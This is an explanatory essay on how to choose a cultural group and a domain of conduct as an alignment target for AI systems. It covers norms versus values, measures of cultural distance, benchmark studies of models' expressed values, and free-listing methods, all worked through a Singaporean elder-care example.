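# Cultural values as targets for AI alignment: choosing a group and a domain, eliciting its norms, and how much can be covered

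## What a culturally specific alignment target has to state

AI alignment is the work of getting artificial intelligence systems to behave as people want, but this definition leaves open which people. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, point out that "what a human wants" could refer to an individual, a group, a company, a country or all of humanity. An alignment target settles this for one system by setting a standard of conduct, stated precisely enough that engineers can train or test the system on it. "Respect local customs" is too vague to be a target, since nobody could use it to mark a reply right or wrong. A culturally specific target takes its standard from a particular group, such as the members of a nation, a religion or a village.

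### Values, norms and facts about a culture

A value is something people hold important across many situations, such as loyalty or independence. A norm is a group's shared expectation about what people should or should not do in a particular kind of situation. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, add that groups maintain norms through upbringing and sanctions, and they define morals separately as judgments of right and wrong that carry a stronger obligation. Drawing on the social sciences, they also report that cultures differ mostly in how much weight people give to the same values. Two towns may therefore both prize respect for parents and independence but have opposite norms about whether a widowed mother should move in with her son.

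Culture includes more than values and norms. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, a 2025 survey of research on language technology by Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, defines culture as the ideas, language and practices that people in a society come to share through interaction. Its taxonomy separates concepts, such as schnitzel or the festival of Diwali, from knowledge, values, and norms, such as the attitude that children should obey their parents. An assistant can know the date of every festival in China, and that people usually eat tofu pudding sweet in the south and salty in the north, without knowing what a son there is expected to do for his father. Such facts are also easier to check than norms, because a cook or a calendar can confirm them, whereas a norm exists only so far as members of a group expect certain conduct of one another. The categories sometimes overlap. Bringing a gift to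 a festival is a custom and often also an expectation, and Liu and colleagues note that researchers sometimes use "common sense" and "norms" interchangeably.

### The nursing-home question and six choices

An adult in Singapore asks an AI assistant whether to move an ageing parent into a nursing home. Part of the answer is legal. Singapore's Ministry of Social and Family Development explains in *About Maintenance of Parents Act* that residents aged 60 and over who cannot provide for themselves may claim maintenance from children who could support them but do not. Since July 2024, a parent with a record of abandoning, abusing or neglecting the child has needed a tribunal's permission to claim. The child's legal duty is to pay a monthly allowance or a lump sum, so where the parent should live is a matter for norms.

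Singaporeans largely agree on the general principle. In 2025, 95.2% of respondents aged 15 to 64 agreed that caring for their parents is their responsibility, up from 93.1% in 2023, according to the ministry's *Marriages and Families are More Stable and Stronger*. But a daughter could agree with that statement whether she has given up her job to nurse her father or pays for his nursing home and visits on Sundays. Wee (2026), a Singaporean gerontologist, argues in the newspaper commentary *Why elderly parents may want to live apart from their adult children* that Singaporeans have come to confuse care with living together. The number of older residents living on their own rose from 41,200 in 2015 to 88,400 in 2025. When researchers at Singapore Management University asked older adults why private assisted living interested them, more than half said they did not want to trouble their children.

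Anyone who wants an assistant's reply to fit local norms has to make six choices first, because none of these figures determines what the reply should be.

The target has to state which group it represents. A cultural community is a group whose members share enough norms and meanings to supply a target, and the user may fit several, such as all Singaporeans, the user's ethnic group, or a congregation. Generation may matter as much as any of these. Wee opens with a 70-year-old widow who turned down her children's invitation to move in because she wanted to keep her morning walks and her wet-market routine.

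The target also needs a cultural domain, meaning a bounded subject on which the group may share answers. "Family" is too broad to ask about, but members can answer from experience about "care of a parent who can no longer live alone." Those answers would not be expected to cover unrelated domains, such as table manners.

The target must also state whether members are reporting personal judgments or perceived-community judgments. A personal judgment is what a member thinks is right, while a perceived-community judgment is what a member believes the community expects, whether or not the member agrees. The same respondent may think a good nursing home is acceptable and be sure that their aunts will call it abandonment. An assistant could use personal judgments to reassure a user that many people privately approve, and perceived-community judgments to warn that relatives may object. It could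 do neither reliably with a dataset that mixes the two without labels.

The kind of evidence is a separate choice. Elicitation means finding out a group's values or norms from its members. The easiest way is to ask people whether they agree with general statements, which is how the ministry arrived at its 95.2%. Another is to ask for situated judgments, which are about concrete cases. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, a 2026 audit of language models (the text-producing systems behind AI assistants), describes a case close to the Singaporean one. An eldest child has a career offer abroad, the younger siblings cannot manage alone, relatives call staying a duty, and the parents say they will be fine but are visibly struggling. A respondent's agreement that children should care for their parents does not show what that person would advise in this case. *Whose Values, Which Contexts,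 and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) covers much of this in the three questions of its title.

Members will disagree, so the builder needs a rule for combining their answers, and the choice of rule changes the advice users get. Suppose 60 of 100 members would accept the nursing home and 40 would not. The assistant could follow the majority, describe the split to the user, or work from two targets if most of the 40 belong to one subgroup.

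Finally, some limits have to hold whatever the group expects. A community might expect the unmarried daughter, but never her brothers, to give up work, or might think it proper to move a parent by deceiving him about where the car is going. Dönmez and Falenska suggest a "moral floor" against serious harm, deception and coercion, which would stay fixed while local norms and personal settings vary above it. The assistant would then refuse to help deceive the parent even if most neighbours approved. It is less clear whether the floor would rule out the expectation placed on the daughter, because there is no sharp line between family pressure and coercion.

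Researchers often leave these choices unstated. Dönmez and Falenska reviewed 281 papers from 2022 to 2025 on the social side of alignment, all from the main archive of computational linguistics. Annotators labelled each paper's target from its title and abstract, most often as "underspecified". Some of those papers may well define the target in the main text. But Dönmez and Falenska also read part of the collection closely, including all the papers on values, morals and culture, and there too they often found it unclear which population counted and why. They ask researchers to state whose judgments the data represent, how they handled disagreement, and how far they claim the results generalize.

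### Why some want local targets and others one standard

Engineers may not be able to leave the choice of values until later, because the training method may limit which values they can build in. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, uses the term "simple thesis" for the idea that engineers can first solve the technical problem of making a system follow values reliably, then load in whichever values people prefer. Gabriel doubts that the two parts separate so cleanly. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. This goal resembles act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total happiness. It fits less easily with rights, which forbid certain acts however much good they would do in total.

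Letting the system learn its values from human behaviour does not help either, because somebody still has to choose whose behaviour goes into the data. Gabriel adds that people's existing choices may be mistaken. The nursing-home case has a version of this problem. If developers reward an assistant for satisfying its users, they reward it for satisfying the adult child at the keyboard and not the parent, who is not in the conversation.

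Gabriel compares six things a system could align with: a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their objective interests, and values, meaning what an individual or society believes the system morally ought to do. Gabriel favours principles based on values, partly because they can leave room for a user's wishes while setting limits on them. Local norms matter under this approach because societies hold different values.

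The case for local targets rests on the claim that nobody can write a moral code for everyone. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) states that no single set of values applies across all individuals or cultures, and that even one community may fail to agree. In *Societal and technological progress* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues challenge the assumption that would make a universal code possible, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It holds that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up with the same ethics. They cite disagreements that have persisted despite education, information and time to think, and they want communities to be able to customize AI systems for themselves. These disagreements don't disprove the axiom, because they can't show what people would think under ideal conditions. Leibo and colleagues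 themselves treat it as an axiom that theorists may adopt or drop, as geometers do with the axiom about parallel lines.

Gabriel reaches a similar conclusion without denying that moral truth exists. Even someone who had found the true moral theory could probably not persuade everyone else of it with evidence and reason, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. This seems the stronger argument for a designer because it does not depend on whether moral truth exists.

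The opposite approach is to use one standard everywhere. An ambitious version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), under which AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Leibo and colleagues discuss it as the leading example of the convergence idea. A more modest version is to set only a common minimum, for which Gabriel gives three reasons. First, a society may widely support an oppressive practice. Second, groups of decent people with different norms come into conflict, and tools that each follow one group's norms will not help them settle it. Third, AI may prove hard to divide up by country, as the Internet has.

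Human rights are the usual candidate for the minimum, and thinkers have found grounds for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But Gabriel observes that rights against harm, which have wide support, give no guidance in many situations, while rights to goods and services would give more guidance but have less support. A right against violence, for example, protects the parent in Singapore from abuse but does not settle the choice between the nursing home and the spare room. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that although family obligation means very different things across societies, safety, relationships and the ability to act for oneself matter in a wide range of them and could be the basis for a shared standard. Safety and the ability to act for oneself still conflict when the parent wants to stay at home and is not safe there.

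### What happens when nobody states a target

An AI system will favor some values over others even if its developer finds the choice too contentious to make and ships the system as training left it. *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the AI assistant Claude, provides evidence of this from everyday use.

Anthropic's researchers took 3,307 value terms that the company had earlier collected from Claude's replies and grouped them by hand into 339 values. They then sampled 309,815 conversations in which a user had given Claude a subjective task, with about 5,000 for each combination of three Claude models and the 20 languages most common on the service. An automated tool running on Claude marked each value as present or absent in each conversation. The researchers reduced these marks to four axes using dimensionality reduction, a statistical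 technique that identifies items that tend to occur together. They controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so that differences between languages would not merely reflect users asking for different things.

| Axis | What lies at each end | Where languages stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Deference and caution | Accommodating the user; guarding against risk and harm | Most deference in Arabic, most caution in English |
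| Warmth and rigor | Encouragement and care; accuracy and precision | Most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, most rigor in English and Russian |
| Depth and brevity | Explaining at length; doing only what the user asked | Depth in English, brevity in Arabic |
| Candor and execution | Showing uncertainty; giving a polished, confident answer | Candor in Dutch, execution in Indonesian |

Models also differed. Opus 4.7 leaned 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and often warned of risks unprompted, while Sonnet 4.6 leaned 0.17 towards warmth. These gaps are small compared with the variation between conversations. Anthropic still thinks the differences between languages could matter to users, because a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who ask about the same business plan might form different ideas of how good it is. Two siblings in Singapore who ask about the same parent, one in English and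 one in Chinese, could also form different impressions.

Anthropic does not know what causes the differences, though it suspects the uneven amount and makeup of training text across languages, and it leaves open how much of the variation is desirable. The measurements also have limits, and The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* describes several of them. The four axes account for about 15% of the variation that remains after the controls. A Claude model did the labelling. Anthropic checked for language bias with 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out some remaining effect. The axes also describe manner more than norms. A warm reply in Hindi may favour the nursing home or oppose it, and nobody asked Hindi speakers whether they wanted warmth. The study does establish that Claude's expressed values vary, in Anthropic's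 words, "in ways we didn't deliberately choose".

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, with actual populations, using 55 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey. Across 90 countries, Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84), and least with those of Libya (0.28). The United States came 14th. Pourdavood picked questions on which countries disagree most, so the spread would presumably be narrower on everyday matters. The study also rephrased each question as a request for advice that began by naming the user's country. It did this for twelve countries, not including Singapore. Claude adjusted its framing to the country, but the position behind its advice did not measurably change.

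## Choosing the group: nations, religions, and smaller communities

Anthropic sorted Claude's conversations by language, and Pourdavood sorted survey answers by country. Both labels are easy to obtain, but people with the same label may not share norms about ageing parents. The adult in Singapore may be a citizen, a Tamil speaker, a Hindu, a nurse and a regular on a forum for caregivers. Builders can rarely observe shared norms before choosing whom to ask, so they start with an easily observed label as a proxy.

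### What each label gains and loses

Nation is the usual choice of group, largely because nationality is easy to check. Peterson, Sondergaard and Kara, in *Traversing cultural boundaries in IB* (international business), contrast the explicit boundaries of countries with the implicit ones of cultural groups. A passport shows that someone is Singaporean, but no document identifies the families who expect a daughter-in-law to do the nursing. According to Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, people in one country can also be expected to think alike because they share schools, media and political institutions, and because borders and distance long kept populations apart. The paper adds that these reasons are weakening as people migrate and media cross borders, and that they never applied well where colonial powers drew the borders. Britain, for example, created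 modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience.

| Label | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Nation | Easy to verify; matches laws and public services; large surveys exist | Lumps together regions, classes and ethnic groups |
| Language | An assistant can detect it from the message | Many countries may share one language |
| Ethnicity | Can follow communities that a border cuts through | Some people reject the categories or fit several |
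| Religion | Reaches across borders; often has explicit teaching on family duty | Believers differ by country and by devotion |
| Occupation or class | Follows some values more closely than country does | Members may share values but not customs |
| Online community | Members choose to join and leave a record of what they approve of | Represents those who post and vote, wherever they live |

Language and ancestry are less precise markers of culture than they seem. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, give the example of Hong Kong. Its people are genetically far closer to mainland China than to Britain, but British rule left the city culturally similar to both. Language separates groups better than genes do, though it cannot distinguish Australians, Canadians, Britons and Americans. In Singapore, too,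 an assistant can infer very little about a user's family background from a question typed in English.

### Measuring how well a boundary fits

Taras and colleagues set two conditions for a good boundary. People inside it must hold similar values, and people outside it must hold different ones. Dividing a population into smaller groups makes the first condition easier to meet but the second harder. The residents of one Singaporean housing block may agree closely about nursing homes, but if residents of the next block hold the same view, the boundary between the two blocks is useless.

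The share of the total variance in people's answers that lies between groups captures both conditions in a single statistic. Variance measures how widely answers spread, using their squared distances from an average. Suppose four members of group A and four of group B rate, from 1 to 10, how acceptable it is to move a frail parent into a nursing home. Group A answers 2, 4, 6 and 8, an average of 5. Group B answers 4, 6, 8 and 10, an average of 7.

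The average of all eight ratings is 6, and their squared distances from it add up to 48. Their squared distances from their own group's average add up to 40. The difference of 8 comes from the gap between the two group averages, so the between-group share is 8/48, or about 17%. The remaining 83% is disagreement within the groups. Although the group averages are two points apart, in 6 of the 16 possible pairs of one person from each group, the member of A finds the nursing home at least as acceptable as the member of B does.

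Many survey answers have no meaningful average, such as a choice between four political priorities. Muthukrishna and colleagues therefore adapted a statistic from population genetics, the fixation index, which measures how separate two populations are. Their cultural fixation index treats each survey question like a location in the genome and each answer like a gene variant. For one question the formula is:

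CF<sub>ST</sub> = (H<sub>T</sub> − H<sub>g</sub>) / H<sub>T</sub>

H<sub>T</sub> is the chance that two people drawn at random from both groups combined give different answers, and H<sub>g</sub> is the same chance for two people from the same group. Suppose a third of group A would accept the nursing home and two thirds of group B would. Within either group, two people differ with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.444. Half of the combined population would accept, so two people drawn from it differ with probability 0.5. The index is (0.5 − 0.444) / 0.5, or 0.11. It would be 0 if both groups were split in the same proportions, and 1 if everyone in one group accepted and everyone in the other refused. The distance between two groups is the average of this index over all questions.

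The index compares whole distributions, so it can distinguish groups that look alike on average. For instance, Brazil and Turkey score 38 and 37 on a popular individualism scale, but Brazilians vary more in their beliefs and values.

Muthukrishna and colleagues applied the index to World Values Survey answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries, collected between 2005 and 2014.

| Pair of countries | Cultural distance |
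|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 0.026 |
| United States and Singapore | 0.038 |
| United States and Great Britain | 0.046 |
| China and Vietnam | 0.057 |
| China and Singapore | 0.124 |
| United States and China | 0.150 |
| United States and Egypt | 0.234 |
| Sweden and Colombia | 0.261 |

These numbers rank pairs of countries by distance, but a pair at 0.2 is not twice as far apart as a pair at 0.1. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States, at 0.115 and 0.102, but very far from each other, so countries do not sit along a single line from "Western" to "non-Western".

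By this measure Singapore is closer to the United States than Britain is, and much farther from China, where most Singaporeans have their ancestry. A target drawn from American answers may still not suit a Singaporean family, because the distance is an average over everything from religion to politics, and two countries can be close overall but far apart on the care of parents. A builder could compute the index from family questions alone, which Muthukrishna and colleagues allow for.

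Their coding also discards differences of degree. They merged "strongly agree" with "agree" so that a national habit of answering emphatically would not be mistaken for a difference in belief. On a principle as widely accepted as the duty to care for one's parents, the distance between two countries would be close to zero, even if people in the two countries had different ideas of what the duty involves.

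The same method shows that a national label can hide differences between regions. The average distance between regions was 0.11 in India, 0.09 in the European Union, 0.05 in China and 0.01 in the United States. On average, two Indian regions are farther apart than the United States and Singapore, so "Indian norms" is a much less precise target than "American norms".

### Whether values follow national borders

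Taras and colleagues pooled 558 studies that measured four values: individualism, acceptance of unequal power, competitiveness and discomfort with uncertainty. The values come from a framework that Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, first developed from surveys of IBM staff. Only 16% to 21% of the variance in these values lay between countries, and the rest lay within them.

Some other groupings accounted for more of the variance than country on some values. Occupation accounted for about half the variance in acceptance of unequal power, even though it was split into only seven broad categories, against 32 countries and regions, and having fewer categories normally lowers the between-group share. Country accounted for more of the variance in competitiveness, at 18.5% against 12.8% for occupation. Sex and age accounted for very little. Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in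 Shanghai may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Manhattan than to those of a construction worker in Shanghai.

Each of their data points was the average of a sample of respondents, which removes most of the differences between individuals, so country probably explains even less about any one person. Hofstede himself found that country accounted for 4.2% of the variance in survey answers. But the four values mainly concern work and authority, and Taras and colleagues accept that country may be the best boundary for customs. Country could also matter more for the care of parents, since people in Singapore share one maintenance law and one system of nursing homes.

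Minkov and Hofstede (2012), in *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, concluded that it is. According to van Pinxteren (2019), in *National Culture and Africa Revisited*, they used a program to cluster 299 regions in 28 countries by their average answers to 26 questions about values. If national culture were an illusion, regions from different countries should have been mixed together in the clusters. In Africa, where colonial borders make such mixing most likely, 58 of the 64 regions clustered with others from their own country.

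The two findings are compatible because one concerns individuals or small samples and the other concerns the averages of large groups. Suppose groups A and B in the example above are countries, and researchers survey 100 people in each of ten regions per country. Individual ratings still vary widely, but a region's average will typically be within about 0.2 points of its country's average. A's regions all average near 5 and B's near 7, so a clustering program sorts them perfectly by country, even though 83% of the variance in individual ratings is within countries. A national target can therefore describe fairly well what Singaporean users expect on the whole but still poorly predict what one particular daughter thinks.

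Averages can also hide differences between groups inside a country. Van Pinxteren points out that if two ethnic groups are spread equally over two regions, both regions will match the national average however much the groups differ. He repeated the test with ethnolinguistic groups, based on the ethnic community or home language that people named in the 2014 and 2015 Afrobarometer survey. Across 26 sub-Saharan countries, 126 of 187 groups (67%) clustered with others from their own country. In the five countries that both studies covered, 63% of ethnolinguistic groups and 87% of regions did so.

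Countries differed widely. All nine of Botswana's groups and all twelve of Liberia's formed national clusters, whereas Uganda's 14 groups fell into nine clusters and each of Zambia's four groups fell into a different one. Even the 67% figure may overstate the influence of national culture, because van Pinxteren's questions included the state of the economy and the performance of the president. People in one country are judging the same economy and president, so their answers may agree for reasons unrelated to culture.

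*Is “regional culture” a meaningful concept?* proposes a different test for a boundary. Regions count as meaningful cultural units if they differ along a dimension already known from comparisons between countries, and if that dimension has some of the same causes and consequences. Sixty Russian regions met this test because they differed in individualism, which tracked wealth as it does between countries. This makes it less likely that the regional differences are noise, but it doesn't establish that a region is a better unit than a class or a generation.

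Religions cross all these borders. *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries* (White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan, 2021) applied the cultural fixation index to 243,118 people in 88 countries. People who shared a religion were more alike, both within a country and across countries, but country predicted similarity more strongly than religion did. Some religions also define a more distinct group than others. According to LSE's *Religion binds people culturally across geographic borders*, Christians, Jews and Buddhists resembled nonreligious people on many dimensions, while Hindus, Druze and people who practise ancestor worship differed from them much more.

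For Singapore, a builder could sensibly start with the nation, which matches the law and the available services, and then test whether splitting it by religion, ethnic group, income or generation changes the answers about nursing homes. *Religion and global cultural diversity*, for example, uses survey data that divide people into 2,333 districts and 13 birth cohorts. If Muslim and Buddhist Singaporeans gave nearly the same answers but people under 40 differed from people over 70, the builder should group people by age, even though religion is the more familiar cultural label.

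### Families, publics and online communities

Alignment can also target the values of a group much smaller than a nation or a religion. In *Scopes of Alignment*, Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) distinguish four sizes of audience: dyadic alignment is between one person and one AI system, as with a personal assistant; small-group alignment covers a handful of people; public alignment covers a community; and mass alignment covers everyone. Mass alignment would require a developer to gather values from all of humanity without missing any, and Varshney and colleagues know of no way to do that.

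They propose choosing an audience whose members have fairly few conflicts over values, and narrowing it until few conflicts remain. This could spare engineers the harder problem of reconciling incompatible demands. In the nursing-home case, however, the conflict may be among three members of one family. Narrowing the audience to the adult child using the AI removes the disagreement only by leaving out the parent, who has the most at stake. Low conflict is a good reason to choose a group only if the group still includes everyone the norm concerns.

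Researchers can study more online communities than any other kind of small group. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) built a test from 6,919 communities on Reddit, a discussion site where users vote comments up or down. They regard communities as a middle ground between one standard for everyone, which neglects minority norms, and a separate model for each person, which costs too much and has too little data to learn from.

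A language model summarized each community's 50 most popular posts into a profile of its shared values and outlook. Lin and Wei then took real posts, selected about four contrasting comments on each, and used the votes to estimate how much support each comment had. They compared 17 models on the resulting 12,149 test items, which cover four tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Best result |
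|---|---|---|
| Preference identification | Pick the comment the community liked most | 40% correct (DeepSeek-V3) |
| Preference distribution prediction | Estimate how support divides among the comments | Rank correlation of 0.17 (Grok-4), where 1 is a perfect ordering |
| Community identification | Work out which community produced a pattern of votes | 84% correct (GPT-4o) |
| Community-consistent generation | Write a comment that fits the community | DeepSeek-R1 ranked first in head-to-head comparisons |

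With four options, guessing would give about 25% on the first task, so even the best model had learned only a little about what these communities prefer. All 17 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. The 84% on community identification came mostly from recognizing the subject under discussion, since GPT-4o kept 92% of its accuracy when Lin and Wei withheld the votes and showed only the text. A model might identify a caregivers' forum from talk of dementia and bedsores without being able to predict whether its members approve of nursing homes.

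Accuracy also fell in communities with fewer subscribers. Lin and Wei link the drop to how little data such communities provide. If so, local targets would be harder to learn for small groups, which a broad standard is most likely to neglect. But part of the drop could come from the answer key. In a small community, a few votes decide which comment counts as preferred, so a model may be marked wrong by chance.

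The votes are an uncertain guide to norms. An upvote may mean that the voter agrees, that the comment was funny, or that it suits the forum, so vote counts mix personal judgments with judgments about what the community would approve of. Early comments also have longer to collect votes. Members of a subreddit share an interest, but most of them may never have discussed what children owe their parents.

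Lin and Wei's work on individuals gives some support to using several groups at once. They trained a small model on the community data and used it to predict how individuals had answered sociological surveys. It did better than a model that received only the person's demographic details in the prompt. Religion helped most on questions about citizenship, and social status on questions about the role of government. A profile that combined several identities did best overall. The best way to group the same people may therefore differ between topics such as nursing homes and table manners.

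### Whether a fixed boundary distorts the group

Some critics object to drawing such lines at all. *Against 'softmaxing' culture* (Mwesigwa, 2025) is named after softmax, a function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities and favours the likeliest outputs. Mwesigwa argues that AI does something similar to culture by promoting common expressions, suppressing rare ones, and treating what is frequent as appropriate. Mwesigwa also argues that tests based on fixed definitions of a culture do not solve this problem, because culture changes and depends on relationships. A dataset that uses a fixed definition risks essentialism, the treatment of a group's current habits as its permanent nature.

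In *Scopes of Alignment*, Varshney and colleagues show why scope matters by imagining a mental-health assistant that offers Americans individual strategies and Chinese users solutions centred on family and social harmony. This is a small example of the danger, because many people in China would want the individual strategies, and by Taras and colleagues' figures differences of this kind are mostly within countries. In Singapore, an assistant that followed the rule "Asian families care for their elders at home" would misjudge the widow in Wee's commentary, who preferred not to live with her children.

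Mwesigwa wants researchers to start by asking "when is culture?" rather than "what is culture?", meaning in which situations and relationships a cultural value applies. In the nursing-home case, a family might manage its money without thinking about tradition but feel bound by it when a grandmother needs help bathing. Mwesigwa still accepts some generalization, agreeing with the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu that some cultural universals exist, since people could not otherwise understand one another across cultures. But the essay offers no procedure for testing a system and doesn't settle whom developers should ask.

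The best reply is that a boundary only has to serve a stated use, not capture what a group really is. A hospital in Singapore might want an assistant that warns families how relatives are likely to react to a nursing-home placement. For that purpose, "Singaporeans aged 40 to 70 with a living parent" is a good boundary if it predicts the reactions better than a broader or narrower one would, and the hospital can drop it when it no longer does. Van Pinxteren similarly treats clusters as an aid to understanding that cannot replace a full description of a culture. This approach also makes Mwesigwa's question partly measurable, because researchers can calculate the between-group share separately for each question and see when membership makes a difference.

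The definition of the group should also include a date. *Worldwide divergence of values* tests separately for each survey period which characteristics of countries explain how similar their values are, so the pattern can differ between periods. The number of older Singaporeans living alone more than doubled between 2015 and 2025, so answers about parental care from around 2015 may already be misleading.

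This reply holds only while the target is used as intended, and datasets are easy to copy. Another developer could take the hospital's answers, relabel them "Singaporean family values" and train a general assistant on them. The assistant might then present a prediction about how relatives would react as a rule for what a good daughter does, which is the essentialism Mwesigwa warns about.

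## Choosing a narrow domain of conduct

A hospital that has chosen Singaporeans aged 40 to 70 with a living parent still has to decide which part of family life to ask them about. Anthropologists use a set of interview techniques called cultural domain analysis to learn what people themselves count as part of a subject. Dengah, Brewis and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Using Cultural Domain Analysis in Applied Anthropology*, explain that it typically starts with free listing, in which people name everything they think belongs to the subject. In a pile sort, people then group those items by similarity.

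### Free lists, salience and pile sorts

*Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* (Keddem, Barg and Frasso, 2021) reports that a free-listing interview can take as little as five minutes, and that about 20 interviews are enough for a homogeneous group because more rarely add anything new. Few people are used to answering in lists, so the interviewer may first have them practice by naming all the animals they can think of. The interviewer writes the answers down word for word. Afterwards the researchers merge variants ("visit", "visiting"), then synonyms, then closely related ideas.

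Next they score each item's salience, meaning how readily it comes to members' minds. The usual measure, Smith's S, is higher for items that more people name and that they name earlier. *Witchcraft, Envy, and Norm Enforcement in Mauritius* explains the calculation. The item in position k of an n-item list scores (n + 1 − k)/n, and an item missing from a list scores 0 for that list. An item's Smith's S is its average score over all the lists.

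Suppose four Singaporeans are asked, "What should grown children do for an ageing parent?" One of them, Respondent B, lists five duties and puts money third, so money scores (5 + 1 − 3)/5, or 0.60, on that list.

| Duty | A (4 items) | B (5 items) | C (4 items) | D (2 items) | Smith's S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give money | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Visit | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
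| Take to the doctor | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Live together | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Obey | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Be patient | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Arrange the funeral | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Researchers often plot these scores from highest to lowest and look for the "elbow" where the curve goes flat. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* treats the elbow as the boundary of the salient set, which here would fall after "live together". Others use a numerical cutoff. The Mauritius researchers displayed items above 0.10, while *Formative research in Ethiopia and Bangladesh* looked for a natural break at 0.25 and left room for discretion. Obedience counts as a duty at 0.10 but not at 0.25, so the choice of cutoff matters to a daughter whose father refuses to leave his flat.

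For the pile sort, the researchers write each item on a card and ask people to group the cards that belong together. They then calculate the proportion of people who put each pair of cards in the same pile. If 18 of 20 people put "take to the doctor" with "help with bathing", the pair scores 0.9. If two put "take to the doctor" with "obey", that pair scores 0.1. Software can turn the scores into a map that places high-scoring pairs close together. If the map shows separate clusters for money, bodily care and deference, a builder could base a target on the bodily-care cluster alone.

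### Sound boundaries and failed lists

Members of the group need to recognise the domain. The easiest sign that they do is that they have a term for it, as Singapore's three largest ethnic communities each do for duty to parents. *A Cross-Cultural Study of Filial Piety and Palliative Care Knowledge* gives these terms as *xiao* in Chinese, *seva* in Indian usage and *Ketaatan Kepada Ibu Bapa*, loyalty toward one's parents, in Malay. But a domain doesn't have to have a name. Students in a food course at the University of Minnesota Duluth list "non-poisonous foods you would not eat", an unnamed domain that everyone understands at once.

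Members of the group must also see the items as belonging together. In *Meaning in the Miscellany of a Cultural Domain*, Souleles describes a cultural domain as an area of shared, relational knowledge, so members should know both what its parts are and how they connect. Pile sorts, in which members group cards that name the items, test this. If each person sorts the cards differently, the items do not form a domain.

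These two requirements can conflict with the wish for a narrow domain. *Filial piety and older adult caregiving among Chinese and Chinese-American families* describes *xiao* as a mixture of physical care, love, service, respect and obedience. So the domain that Chinese Singaporeans would recognise by name is much broader than the hospital's question about nursing homes.

Keddem and colleagues take short lists as a sign of a badly conceived question. People also leave out things they know because they forget them or don't realise that the interviewer wants everything, according to *Supplementary Interviewing Techniques to Maximize Output in Free Listing Tasks* (Brewer, 2002). Cleaning the lists can also distort salience scores. If researchers merge "phone" and "visit" into "keep in touch", anyone who named both has that item listed twice, which inflates its salience unless the researchers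 count only the first mention, as in *Parental perspectives on children’s social learning in four cultures*.

Respondents may also fail to mention an important item. *Socio-Ecological Factors That Influence Infant and Young Child Nutrition in Kiribati* reports that breastmilk did not emerge as salient when researchers asked for foods given to young children, so they added it because of its nutritional importance. The invented lists above have a similar gap, since nobody mentions nursing homes. The question was about what children should do, so respondents had no reason to name what they shouldn't. A second prompt, such as "What would people here criticise a son or daughter for?", would probably fill the gap. It would also make clear that the researcher wants perceived-community judgments.

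### Six grounds for preferring one domain to another

Cultural domain analysis can map almost any subject, so a builder needs other criteria for choosing one. Six seem relevant: how much the domain matters to members, how much the group differs from others in it, how often it will come up in use, how much members agree about it, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether informants are available. Yao and colleagues had community members rate questions on criteria similar to the first three. The table gives rough judgments on all six for a general assistant in Singapore.

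| Consideration | Table manners | Care of elderly parents | Blasphemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance to members | Low | High | Very high for some believers, low for other people |
| Difference from other groups | Visible but often shallow | Modest on the principle, larger in hard cases | Large |
| Likelihood of arising | Occasional | Frequent | Rare as a question, likelier in jokes and fiction |
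| Agreement | High | High on the duty, lower on what it requires | High in a devout congregation, low across the nation |
| Cost of error | Embarrassment | A parent's safety, a career, a family rift | Deep offence and, in some countries, prosecution |
| Informants | Almost any adult | Many, including the parents | Few who will speak freely |

Table manners are an easy domain to choose because people within a society generally agree on which everyday behaviour suits which situation, according to research summarised in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, though norms differ between societies and change over time. Etiquette is also easy to turn into test items. *CultureForest* (2026), a benchmark that takes its norms from an expert-checked online guide, labels each norm with a country, a domain and a topic. One entry states that bargaining is an acceptable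 way to negotiate in Afghan business meetings. But even simple items about etiquette can mislead. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, cite a quiz question about which utensils Chinese people usually use. The right answer includes chopsticks and also spoons or forks, depending on the context, but a model may always answer "chopsticks".

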